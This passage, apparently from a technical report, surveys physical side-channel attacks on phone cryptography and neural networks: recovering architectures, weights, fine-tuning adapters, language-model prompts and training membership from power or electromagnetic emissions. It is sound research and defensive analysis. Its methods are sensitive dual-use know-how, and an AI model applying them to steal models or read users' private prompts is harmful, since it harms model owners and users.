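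Android made a bigger difference. In the second test, the team's own app ran OpenSSL on unmodified Android 13, which chose the processor core. Of 100 signatures, 57 clearly ran on a larger core at 787 MHz. The others ran on a different core or at a different speed, or their traces were too noisy for the software to identify. The team trained its network only for that most common case. Training took five days because the phone could mark the start of a recording only by switching on its vibration motor, which it could do about once a second. Accuracy fell to 92%, and interference of unknown origin covered parts of most traces.

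Eleven of the 20 test traces were usable. The team analysed two of them and got 416 and 387 of 521 bits right, compared with about 260 expected from guessing. Even a trace without interference would contain around 42 wrong bits at 92% accuracy. With no clue to which bits were wrong, there would be about 2<sup>207</sup> possible combinations of their positions.

Combining several signatures didn't solve the problem either. The lattice program that the team tried needs a run of consecutive bits at one end of each nonce, and it tolerates hardly any errors. With 50 signatures and 20 known bits in each, about 99% of the 20-bit runs have to be entirely correct, which requires more than 99.95% accuracy per bit. Keeping only the guesses that the network rated at least 99% certain raised the accuracy to 94.6% but discarded two thirds of the bits. The experiment on Android therefore didn't recover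 a private key. A lattice method that tolerates more errors could recover one from measurements of the same quality.

### What an attacker still needs

The attacks of 2016 to 2021 threatened people who never let go of their phones, since a probe under a café table was enough. On the Fairphone, the metal lids over the chip and its capacitors blocked nearly all the useful signal, and the screen and casing removed it completely. With the probes that Oberhansl and colleagues used, an attacker therefore has to take the phone apart. They also trained and tested on the same phone. An attacker would probably want to train on a second phone of the same model, and small manufacturing differences or a slightly shifted probe can lower the accuracy. In 2018 the *One&Done* team trained on one Linux board and attacked seven others with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has shown this for a phone as complex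 as the Fairphone.

An attacker who has an unlocked phone, or one with an easily guessed PIN, can read most of the owner's data without a side channel, and would measure emissions to copy keys that the phone lets apps use but not read. With such a copy, a thief can return the phone and keep signing in the owner's name. An app can make this attack harder by asking for a fingerprint each time it uses a key. As with smartcards, the attacker may also be the owner, who might want to deny a signature later by showing that the key was not safe.

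If the phone stays locked, the attacker can measure only cryptographic operations that the phone carries out by itself, such as decrypting an incoming message. The attacker can trigger some of these by sending messages. Many Android phones restart after three days without being unlocked, which can stop automatic decryption, but the attacker has time for at least some measurements before then. A good screen lock therefore also protects against many physical attacks.

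### Trusted execution environments and secure elements

Phones have two kinds of protected storage for keys. A trusted execution environment is a mode of the main processor that isolates code and data from all other software, including the operating system. It protects keys from malicious apps, but it runs on the same circuits as everything else and emits the same kind of signals. A secure element is a separate chip, built like the one in a smartcard, with hardware defences against physical attack.

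Secure elements are less common and slower than trusted execution environments. All twelve phones released after January 2022 in a database that Oberhansl and colleagues consulted had a trusted execution environment, but only five had a secure element that apps could use. Even on those five, Android uses the trusted execution environment unless an app requests the secure element. Messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram don't request it, because they encrypt too much data for the slower chip. Secure elements can also be attacked. Researchers have extracted an ECDSA key from the secure element in Google's Titan security key, after finding a flaw in the chip's protected code.

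Oberhansl and colleagues conclude that all smartphones need certified secure elements. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they attacked OpenSSL, whose code is public, and not the secret code inside any manufacturer's trusted execution environment, which may contain countermeasures. On Android, they also did not get a complete key. Their stronger argument is that people keep phones for years, nobody can replace the chip in a phone already sold, and the software fixes tested so far have only weakened the leak.

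The researchers have in mind the European Union's planned digital identity wallet, whose rules require certified, tamper-resistant hardware for the keys that prove a citizen's identity. For phones without such hardware, the plan is to keep those keys on a remote server. But the phone would still have to prove to the server that it is the right phone, using a key stored in its trusted execution environment. For now, the researchers suggest asking users for a second factor, such as an electronic identity card, which is itself a smartcard.

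## Why did neural networks become a target?

A 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues lists 27 physical attacks on neural networks, the earliest from 2018. Researchers usually give four reasons for their interest: trained models are valuable, many run on devices that an attacker can physically access, their arithmetic suits correlation power analysis, and the chips that run them seldom have defences against it. Each reason is true of some models, but the most valuable models do not run on devices that an attacker can physically access.

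### What a trained model is worth

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's large language model, cost about $490 million. The estimate multiplies 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be much higher or lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times what it did when GPT-4 appeared in 2023.

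Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up about 23% and 12% of this kind of spending. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on all computing, including training, rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

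Someone who copies the finished weights avoids all these costs, including those of the failed experiments. But the theft is worth less than the original cost, because a competitor can catch up in other ways. As Denain and Wu point out, a company that learns which ideas worked for the leaders can get similar results for a fraction of the price.

Models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train are far larger than any whose weights a physical attack has extracted. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked a version of EfficientNet, a compact network for recognising images. Such a model costs less to train, but its owner still has to collect and label a specialised set of examples, pay scarce experts, and run many graphics processors for days or weeks. Companies therefore often treat the result as a trade secret.

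### What a thief can do with the weights

The most obvious reason to steal a network's weights is to get a free copy of the model. A customer who had the weights of a paid service would no longer need the subscription and could let others use the model. The copy also keeps its value if the owner later updates the original, because the thief can train it further on other data. The thief can also run it without the provider's limits on the number of queries.

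Weights also help an attacker make the original network give wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause such an error, for example a traffic sign with a few marks that make a car misread it. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes have the most effect. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5, −1 and 4 and the inputs 2, 3 and 1, which give a weighted total of 2. An attacker who can change each input by only 0.1 raises the first and third, whose weights are positive, and lowers the second. The total rises to 2.55, whereas raising all three inputs would bring it only to 2.35. An image has thousands of pixels, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a different answer.

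Without the weights, the attacker has to find such changes by querying the target repeatedly, or by testing them on a similar network and hoping they carry over. Horváth and colleagues expect that even weights with some errors would work well for finding them. They add that weights can expose the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the data from the model.

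### What the inputs reveal

A model's owner wants to protect its weights, but its user may care more about protecting the inputs. A face-recognition camera processes pictures of passers-by, a hospital device processes scans, and a language model processes what its user types. This data may be encrypted on its way to the device, but the chip has to decrypt it before the network can use it.

Many people run language models on their own hardware to keep their prompts private. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tested that protection in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, using a Raspberry Pi 5 single-board computer running Meta's small language model Llama 3.2 1B. They placed a magnetic probe on the underside of the board, opposite the processor, and recorded the processor's emissions while the model generated one of 50 health and privacy terms, such as "cancer" or "HIV". A classifier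 trained on such recordings identified the term with 97.2% accuracy. The team also recovered the general meaning of some prompts.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The prompt told the model to answer with exactly two words, the second being the keyword. The processor ran at a fixed 1.5 GHz, and an electrical signal marked the moment to analyse. The team does not assume a real attacker would have that signal. The attacker it assumes can't touch the victim's software, operating system or network connection, but must get a probe very close to the chip while the victim is using it.

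### Devices in the attacker's hands

Companies increasingly run models on cameras, drones and cars instead of in data centres. As Qaiss and colleagues explain, this shortens delays, keeps the product working when the connection fails and avoids sending users' data to the cloud. These edge devices usually have no function for reading out the model's weights, but the buyer has physical access to the chip that processes them.

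As with smartcards, the attacker may be the customer, who can also buy a second device for profiling. Other people may also have access to the device. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its neural network model.

The hardware that runs a neural network can be easier to reach than a phone's. *BarraCUDA* attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with graphics processors, used in robots and cameras. On the newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, the silicon is exposed on top of the package, whereas the Fairphone's chip sat under a metal lid. Recording the traces took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer.

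Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. That advice can help a factory or hospital keep strangers away from its equipment, but it doesn't help a company that sells cameras with a secret model inside, because the customers who might steal the model have physical access to the cameras.

### How a weight resembles a key byte

A weight stored in eight bits has 256 possible values, as many as a key byte in AES, and the chip multiplies it by an input that the attacker can often choose or observe. Even 16-bit weights may leave few candidates. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *Kraken* that all weights in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B lie in a range with only 5,106 representable numbers.

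A network also uses each weight far more often than AES uses a key byte at the start of an encryption. Many image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and calculate a weighted sum at every position. A kernel of 3 by 3 weights fits into an image of 224 by 224 pixels in 222 × 222 = 49,284 positions, so the chip multiplies each of the nine weights by 49,284 inputs in a single run. In a language model, the chip multiplies each weight by a new input for every word or word fragment in the prompt. *Kraken* combined several uses of the same weight from each trace and could identify the weight with only about 10,000 traces.

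In other respects, neural networks suit side-channel attacks poorly, because multiplication is much more orderly than the substitution table in AES. If the input is 3, the weights 1, 2 and 4 give the products 3, 6 and 12, or 0011, 0110 and 1100 in binary. All three products have two ones. For any other positive whole-number input, the three products also have the same number of ones as each other, because doubling a whole number only moves its bits one place to the left. An attacker who predicts the Hamming weight of the product therefore can't tell these three weights apart, however many traces they collect. For this reason, attacks often use the Hamming distance between successive partial sums.

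A network also has many more secrets to recover, with thousands to billions of weights compared with the 16 key bytes of AES-128. The attacker knows only the first layer's inputs, and has to calculate the second layer's inputs from the weights already recovered, including any wrong ones. However, unlike a key, which is useless if one bit is wrong, a network may still work with slightly wrong weights.

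### Chips without defences

The attacks in the survey also share the assumption that the target has no countermeasures. This alone doesn't prove that products lack them, since researchers tend to start with unprotected targets. Better evidence comes from the *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* experiments, in which networks leaked their weights while running on TensorRT, Nvidia's own software for running networks on its graphics processors. TensorRT times several ways of doing each calculation on the chip and picks the fastest.

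A secure element exists to protect keys, so its maker can accept a slower chip, whereas a neural network's users are directly worse off when its arithmetic is slower. Researchers have adapted several defences from cryptography, including masking, but Horváth and colleagues note that these slow the calculation and take up extra chip area. Manufacturers also had little reason to add them before anyone had shown that weights leak.

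### Architecture, weights and inputs

Horváth and colleagues sort the attacks by what the attacker wants to find. In all of them, the attacker can get close to the device, record its power draw or emissions, and practise on an identical copy. The attacker's goal determines what else they need to know.

| Target | Use to the attacker | Further knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Building a similar model; preparing an attack on the weights | None, or the inputs |
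| Weights | Copying the model | Inputs and architecture, sometimes also the chip's design |
| Exact inputs | Reading private data | Architecture, weights and size of the input |
| Rough content of inputs | Seeing an outline or category | Architecture, size of the input, or both |

Twelve of the 27 attacks target only the architecture or parts of it, and five of these don't require the attacker to know the inputs. They assume that the designer used common building blocks, such as square kernels and one of four popular nonlinear functions. An attacker who recognises the architecture may also be able to get the weights, because many products use a well-known network with weights that anyone can download.

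To recover secret weights, an attacker needs to know the architecture, because it determines which weight the chip multiplies by which input, and in what order. Of the eleven attacks on weights, four recover the architecture first and seven assume the attacker already knows it. Two of those seven also assume the attacker knows the hardware design. The attacker must also know the inputs, and in some attacks choose them. A camera's owner can point it at prepared pictures, but may not know exactly what numbers reach the network after the camera crops and adjusts the image.

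To recover exact inputs, the attacker reverses the roles of the two factors, treating the weights as known and the input as the secret. The attack therefore needs both the architecture and the weights, and any error in the weights carries over into the recovered input. The attacker also can't average many traces of the same input, since a security camera never records exactly the same frame twice. Recovering only an outline or a category requires much less. Horváth and colleagues identified handwritten digits from emissions without using either the architecture or the weights.

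An attacker can skip the first two steps if the model is openly available. One version of the Raspberry Pi attack depended on this. Alhalawani and colleagues estimated an internal state of Llama from the emissions, then multiplied it by the model's public weights to find the most likely next word.

The attacker's access to the device also differs. An attacker who wants the weights can own the device and repeat the same measurement as often as necessary, while one who wants the inputs usually has to measure someone else's device as that person uses it.

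### Models that anyone can copy from an app

An app that runs a neural network on a phone usually contains the model as a file, and anyone can download the app and take it apart, so a thief often doesn't need a probe. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models.

Many developers don't try to prevent model theft. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a way to mark models so that owners can recognise stolen copies, attributes this to developers knowing little about the threat. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues' finding that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. In total, about 80% of the apps had models that were either unprotected or extractable despite protection.

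Encryption often fails because the app has to decrypt the model to use it. A tool called DeMistify exploits this. It finds the app's code that runs the model and generates scripts that call it directly, bypassing any licence check. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. By comparison, the 2026 review reports that attempts to read models from memory or through side channels often fail on real apps, even when they succeed in a test set-up.

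This is a strong objection to side-channel attacks on phone apps, but it doesn't apply to every device. The measurements concern Android apps, which anyone can copy to a computer. The maker of a camera or a car controls both hardware and software and can make the model much harder to copy. *BarraCUDA* considers such a device and assumes that its software has no flaw through which an attacker could read the weights.

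Recent phones often run networks on a dedicated accelerator, a part of the system on chip that does little except multiply and add. A search of research preprints found no physical attack that recovers weights from a phone's own AI accelerator, though one may exist. Of the 27 attacks in the 2024 survey, 13 targeted FPGAs, eight general-purpose processors and six graphics processors. The earlier weight-recovery attacks that Qaiss and colleagues list in November 2026 were on the same three kinds of chip. The closest of these to a phone accelerator is a graphics processor on a Jetson board, but the attackers had bare silicon and could run the network in isolation. Researchers also have less reason to try because most models in apps can be copied easily.

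### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy a model without seeing its weights. In a query-based attack, they send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train a substitute network to reproduce them. They can then choose further inputs likely to reveal the most about how the two models still differ. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that achieved performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, with minimal resources.

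Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024, and that this considerably shortened their development times and reduced their training costs. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax alone.

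Measuring a chip looks slow by comparison. After the traces were collected and aligned, *BarraCUDA* needed about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would take one machine more than 11,000 years. The work can be divided among many machines, but a billion weights is small for a language model.

Distillation produces a copy that behaves like the original but doesn't have the same weights, and the attacker has to pay for its training. The provider can watch for suspicious queries, limit the number per customer or make the outputs less precise. According to the US agencies, the accused companies got around such controls with shared subscriptions, proxy services and automatic switching between access routes. Someone who measures their own device also has to run the model many times, but no provider sees the queries.

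Mathematicians have found ways to calculate a network's exact weights from queries alone. According to Qaiss and colleagues, these methods work only on fairly small, simple networks that use high-precision numbers, typically 64-bit. They don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks that the side-channel researchers want to copy. A physical attack is therefore most useful when the attacker holds the device running the model, the software is well protected, and the attacker wants the weights themselves, not just a model that behaves similarly.

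### Fine-tuned models as a smaller secret

Few of the most expensive models meet that description. Grok 4 and its competitors run in data centres, where a customer can send queries but can't put a probe on the chip. The *Kraken* and Raspberry Pi experiments used Llama 3.2 1B as their language model, and Meta has published its weights, so an attacker can get them without a side channel.

What may be secret is a company's modification of such a model. Most companies can't afford to train a large language model, so they take an open one and adapt it to their purpose with data of their own. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two much narrower tables:

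$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If $B$ has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 2,048 columns, they have 32,768 weights in total, 128 times fewer than $W$. Together, $B$ and $A$ are called an adapter, and they hold everything the company has added. *Kraken* argues that an attacker who recognises the open model needs to extract only the adapter.

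This reduces the work a great deal, but the attacker still has to recover tens of thousands of weights for each table the company has adapted. The reduction also depends on the developer keeping the adapter separate. If the developer instead adds $BA$ to $W$ before delivering the model, which makes it run faster, all 4.2 million weights may change slightly, and the attacker has to measure small deviations from known values.

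The *Kraken* experiments did not extract an adapter either. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network, using a probe at the chip and inputs it had chosen. On the language model, the team searched for individual weights of the published original model and assumed it already knew the other seven weights in the same sum.

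## What do measurements reveal about a network's layers and inputs?

An attacker who wants a network's weights first needs its architecture, and a recording of the chip at work, called a trace, often reveals much of it. A network performs a few kinds of operation in a fixed order, and each kind produces its own pattern in the signal. Reading these patterns is a form of simple power analysis, the method that revealed the 16 rounds of DES on a smartcard. The weights' values barely change the trace's overall shape, so one trace may be enough.

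### Counting neurons by eye

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to work out a network's structure from measurements of ordinary embedded chips. The team attacked two microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in appliances and sensors. One was an 8-bit Atmel chip, whose package they cut open, and the other was a 32-bit ARM chip running at 84 MHz. They recorded emissions with a probe close to the chip, which also sent a signal marking the start and end of each calculation. They assumed an attacker who can feed the network known inputs but doesn't know its architecture and has none of its training data.

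A microcontroller calculates one neuron at a time, performing the multiplications first and then applying a nonlinear function called the activation function. These two stages look so different in a trace that the team could count the neurons by eye. One test network had a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) with six neurons, and another had three hidden layers with six, five and five. *SCA Strikes Back*, a later article by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, shows a close-up of one neuron in a larger network. The close-up has 20 peaks for multiplications and then one for the activation function, ReLU, so the neuron has 20 inputs.

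An attacker can identify the activation function from how long it takes to run. ReLU only compares the total with zero. Sigmoid, which squeezes the total into the range 0 to 1, and tanh, which squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, require powers of the number *e* and a division. Softmax, which turns the last layer's scores into probabilities, requires a power of *e* for every possible answer. The team timed each function on the 8-bit chip for 2,000 random inputs.

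| Activation function | Shortest time (µs) | Average (µs) | Longest time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 184.9 | 210.7 |
| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 189.1 | 222.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 813.7 | 877.2 |

An attacker can tell tanh from sigmoid by timing many inputs. A single measurement of 185 microseconds could come from either function, but tanh is sometimes much faster, and its times differ less between positive and negative totals.

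In the small networks, the boundaries between layers were harder to find than the neurons, because every layer repeats the same pattern. Batina and colleagues used correlation to determine which layer a neuron belongs to. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the network's inputs by its weights, while one in the second layer multiplies the first layer's outputs. The attacker tries to recover the neuron's weights under each assumption, and the correct one gives the higher correlation. The attacker therefore recovers the structure and weights together, one layer at a time.

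### A layer's size from its duration

On a chip that does one thing at a time, the duration of a layer depends directly on its size. If the layer has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ neurons, it takes

$$T = n_{\text{out}} \, (n_{\text{in}} \, t_m + t_a)$$

where $t_m$ is the time for one multiplication and addition, and $t_a$ the time for the activation function. An attacker can measure both on a profiling device.

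Suppose $t_m$ is 12 microseconds and $t_a$ is 6, which is about right for ReLU in the table. The network has 10 inputs, and its trace shows two layers that last 2,016 and 1,590 microseconds. Each neuron in the first layer takes 10 × 12 + 6 = 126 microseconds, and 2,016 ÷ 126 = 16, so the layer has 16 neurons. Their outputs are the inputs of the second layer, where each neuron takes 16 × 12 + 6 = 198 microseconds. Dividing 1,590 by 198 gives 8.03. The number of neurons must be whole, so the second layer has 8, and the remainder is measurement error.

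The attacker can use the same rule to catch mistakes. If they had counted 17 neurons in the first layer, each neuron in the second would take 210 microseconds and the second layer would have 7.57 neurons, which is impossible.

Convolutional layers are harder to work out from their duration because they have more settings. A layer with 25 kernels of 3 by 3 weights performs 225 multiplications at every position of a black-and-white image, and so does a layer with nine kernels of 5 by 5 weights. An attacker can't tell the two apart by duration alone and needs further clues, such as the sizes of the neighbouring layers.

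### Why parallel chips blur the pattern

A graphics processor carries out thousands of multiplications at once, so its trace doesn't show neurons one after another. Doubling the number of neurons may not slow the layer down if the chip has idle cores. Software can also change the trace, as when Nvidia's TensorRT merges some layers into one operation. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists varying input sizes, mixed number formats and the chip's task scheduling as further sources of noise.

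The trace still shows where one step, such as a convolution, ends and another begins. The processor has to finish a step before it starts the next one that uses the result, and its power draw drops sharply while it waits for the last cores to finish. To identify each kind of step, attackers run networks they know on a similar chip, record the traces and train a classifier on them.

### Reading layers from a power cable

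Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, tracked a graphics card's workload with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of the card's power cable. The current in the cable varies with the workload, and so does the magnetic field it produces. The sensor takes only 47,000 readings a second, which is too slow to pick up individual values but fast enough to follow the workload from step to step.

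The attacker needs to know the dimensions of the inputs but not their values, and has to submit many inputs at once. For common image networks, each batch held 64 to 96 pictures, because one picture doesn't keep the card busy enough. The attacker also needs a card of the same model, running the same software, to train the classifier.

The team trained the classifier on about 71,000 steps from 500 networks, some randomly generated and some well known. On new networks running on an Nvidia Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly. That figure is high largely because three quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which are easy to recognise. The classifier recognised only about half of the readings from sigmoid functions. The reconstructed sequence of steps was entirely correct for 40 of the 64 test networks.

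Next, the attack estimates the settings of each layer from the length and shape of its part of the trace, then adjusts the estimates until the layers fit together. For a convolutional layer, the width of the output normally follows from the width of the input by

$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2p - k}{d} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where $k$ is the width of the kernel, $d$ is the distance it moves at each step, $p$ is the number of extra pixels added at each edge, and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel that moves two pixels at a time turns an image 224 pixels wide into an output 111 wide. Each layer's output also has to match the next layer's input. If the first estimates are 63.4 and 64.8, the closest whole number that suits both is 64. The initial estimates for convolutional layers were already 96% to 97% accurate on average.

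This attack reveals the architecture but not the weights, so the attacker still has to train the copy. Maia and colleagues trained a reconstruction of the 101-layer network ResNet-101 to sort small photographs into ten categories. It classified 91.9% correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original. They also used reconstructed networks to make adversarial examples, which caused errors in the original ResNets in 84% to 99% of attempts, roughly as often as examples made with the exact architecture. However, they trained the copies on the same data as the originals, which an attacker often doesn't have.

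The results carried over to a second card of the same model, where the classifier labelled 94.5% of the readings correctly. They carried over less reliably to card models missing from the training set. Accuracy was 94% for a card with closely related models in the set, but 61% for the oldest card. The method also assumes that the layers follow one another without complicated branches.

The sensor has to be almost touching the cable. *Clairvoyance* (Liang and colleagues, 2022), whose full title describes an attack "through Obstacles at a Distance", removed that restriction. It uses the waves that a graphics processor radiates into the far field, where an attacker needs an antenna instead of a small probe. According to the survey by Horváth and colleagues, the attack recovers the number and types of layers without requiring the attacker to know the inputs.

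### Recognising a standard design

Many developers use a ready-made architecture, which makes the task much simpler. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues held a probe over the unopened chip of an Nvidia Jetson Nano board and only had to find out which of 15 popular image networks was running.

Some of the networks were easy to tell apart by eye. Three versions of DenseNet produced nearly the same pattern but took different amounts of time. Two unrelated designs, NASNet and EfficientNet-B4, took about equally long, but NASNet's signal often dropped almost to zero. The team then trained a classifier. To make sure it recognised the architecture and not particular weights, they created eight versions of each network with random weights and kept three for testing. The classifier was right for 99% of the 900 test traces, using one trace per decision.

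The attacker has to know that the device is running one of the 15 networks, because the classifier will label any other network as one of them. The team trained and tested on the same board, slowed its graphics processor to 76 MHz and used a signal that marked the start of each run. The results apply to this processor and one version of TensorRT.

For custom designs, the team suggests building up a network on a profiling device. The attacker runs only the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and notes how each added layer changes the trace. The team demonstrated this on a three-layer network.

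### Google's Edge TPU and newer accelerators

Dedicated neural network accelerators are a harder target, since their makers publish less about them. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices. Their method creates its reference templates during the attack instead of training a classifier in advance, which would have limited it to networks like those in the training set. In principle, an attacker who knows the first few layers can run them on a profiling device with each candidate for the next layer and keep the candidate whose trace best matches the target's.

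The attack in *TPUXtract* recovers a layer's type, its number of neurons or kernels, the kernel size, stride, padding, and activation function. The paper reports an accuracy of 99.91%. NC State, the researchers' university, says they reported the weakness to Google. This is the closest result so far to an attack on a phone's own accelerator, but it recovers the architecture and not the weights.

Newer work covers other kinds of accelerator. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) targets the configuration of the accelerator's own circuits. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack on chips that compute inside their memory, in which the fixed order of weight reads reveals the layer types.

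Their own experiment of October 2026 shows that a language model's structure is just as visible. On the Raspberry Pi, the trace begins with one long block while the model processes the prompt. A shorter block follows for each further token the model generates, so an attacker can count these tokens. A close-up of one block shows the 16 transformer layers (the repeated units that make up most of the model), followed by the multiplication that scores every possible next token. This model's architecture is public, but the pattern shows an attacker which part of the trace to analyse.

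### Outlines of images

The first attack on a network's inputs came before most of this work. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the power draw of an FPGA while it ran a network that recognises handwritten digits. The chip keeps the most recent rows of pixels in a small memory called a line buffer so that it can slide a kernel across the image. It draws less power in the empty background, where each pixel replaces an identical one and few bits flip, than where the pen has left a mark.

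The team considered two attackers. The first can only record the power draw, which it uses to separate the digit from the background and recover an outline. The second can first run known images on the chip to learn how the signal depends on the pixels, and then recovers the image in more detail. The recovered digits were clear enough to recognise with high accuracy.

Neither attacker needs the weights. In their survey, Horváth and colleagues say the attacker must know the architecture and the dimensions of the input. Handwritten digits are an easy case because they are bright strokes on a uniform background. An outline of a crowded street reveals much less. The attack also relies on the line buffer, which not every chip has.

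### Exact inputs from one trace

Batina and colleagues looked for a method that works with any ordinary multiplication. An attacker usually can't record the same input twice, so the attack has to work from a single trace. The team relied on the chip multiplying each input by a different weight for every neuron in the first layer. With 40 neurons, one trace contains 40 multiplications of each unknown input.

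The attacker cuts the trace into one piece per multiplication and applies correlation power analysis to the pieces as if they were separate traces. The known weights take the place of a cipher's inputs, and the unknown input takes the place of the key. The attack worked reliably with 20 or more multiplications, and the team considers it suitable for networks with at least 40 neurons in the first hidden layer.

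The attacker has to know the architecture and the weights, so the attack works only on public networks and on those whose weights the attacker has already recovered. The team demonstrated it on a slow, simple chip that multiplies one pair of numbers at a time. On a chip that performs hundreds of multiplications at once, their signals overlap and the attacker can't separate them this way.

Researchers have since extended input attacks to faster hardware. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from the Edge TPU, the same type of chip from which Kurian and colleagues extracted architectures. Mohammadi and colleagues also list attacks that target inputs through shared cloud FPGAs, without a probe.

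### Text from a language model

The Raspberry Pi attack uses the step at the end of each block when the model scores all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. This step takes 22.5 milliseconds, during which the oscilloscope produces about 11 million readings. Alhalawani and colleagues first trained classifiers directly on these readings, but they identified only 5% to 7% of the words, compared with 2% for guessing among the 50 words. The researchers reached 97.2% by converting each trace into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and giving it to a network already trained to recognise ordinary photographs.

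The attacker must first collect traces of each word on a profiling device. Accuracy was 66% with 100 traces per word and 89% with 250. A classifier of this kind can only output words from its list.

The version of the attack that uses the model's public weights isn't limited to a list, because it estimates from the emissions the 2,048 numbers from which the model calculates its scores. For words in the profiling set, it ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 94.3% of the time. For other words, the right token was in the top 100 67% of the time, with a median rank of 54. That is far better than chance, but an attacker would more often learn the topic than the word. In one version of the attack, for example, the word "clinic" produced guesses such as "doctor" and "patient".

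The same 2,048 numbers also depend on everything in the prompt. The team ran about 2.7 million prompts through the public model in software, recorded the numbers for each, and trained a second model to turn them back into text. This required no further measurements, but it did require the public model's exact weights, so it would be harder to spy on someone who runs a privately modified model this way.

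### Was an example in the training data?

Power measurements can also reveal whether a network was trained on a particular example. Membership inference, as this attack is called, normally uses the network's answers, because networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) shows that an attacker can infer membership from power measurements without seeing any answers.

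The attacker needs physical access to the device, an identical device for profiling, and further data of the same kind as the training data. They must also be able to submit the record in question and know its correct label and the architecture, but they don't need the weights.

The attacker trains several substitute networks on this other data, so they know which examples each one was trained on. They run the substitutes on the profiling device, record the power draw, and train a classifier to tell training examples from new ones. The power draw differed most near the end of the calculation, where the chip compares the final scores and picks the highest.

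The team tested two microcontrollers with networks trained on 2,000 small images each. The table gives the results for the simpler of two network types on a 32-bit chip. The attack score is the chance that the classifier rates a random training example above a random new one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many training examples the attacker finds while wrongly flagging at most 1% of new examples.

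| Images | Network's accuracy on training data | Network's accuracy on new data | Attack score | Training examples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 92% | 0.62 | 1.4% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 100% | 83% | 0.68 | 3.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85% | 25% | 0.80 | 6.8% |
| Photographs (CINIC-10) | 94% | 19% | 0.91 | 19.7% |

The best results came from networks that had memorised their training data and learned little else. A network that classifies only 19% of new photographs correctly, when guessing among ten categories would give 10%, has no practical use. An attacker who can see such a network's answers could assume that every example it gets right was in the training set and be correct about 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the power attack. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only examples that the network had classified correctly, the attack score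 fell from 0.91 to 0.69, so most of the attack's advantage came from detecting wrong answers.

More training data also weakened the attack. For handwritten digits, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.57 when the number of training images rose from 200 to 5,000. The risk is therefore greatest for models trained on small collections of sensitive records, such as scans of patients with a rare disease, though the experiments covered only everyday images.

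## How are individual weights recovered?

Once an attacker knows a network's architecture, they can try to recover its weights, which takes many more traces. All eleven attacks on weights in the survey by Horváth and colleagues compare measurements with a prediction for each possible value, as attacks on AES do for key bytes.

### Guessing one weight at a time

The usual target is the partial sum, which starts at zero and which the chip updates after each multiplication:

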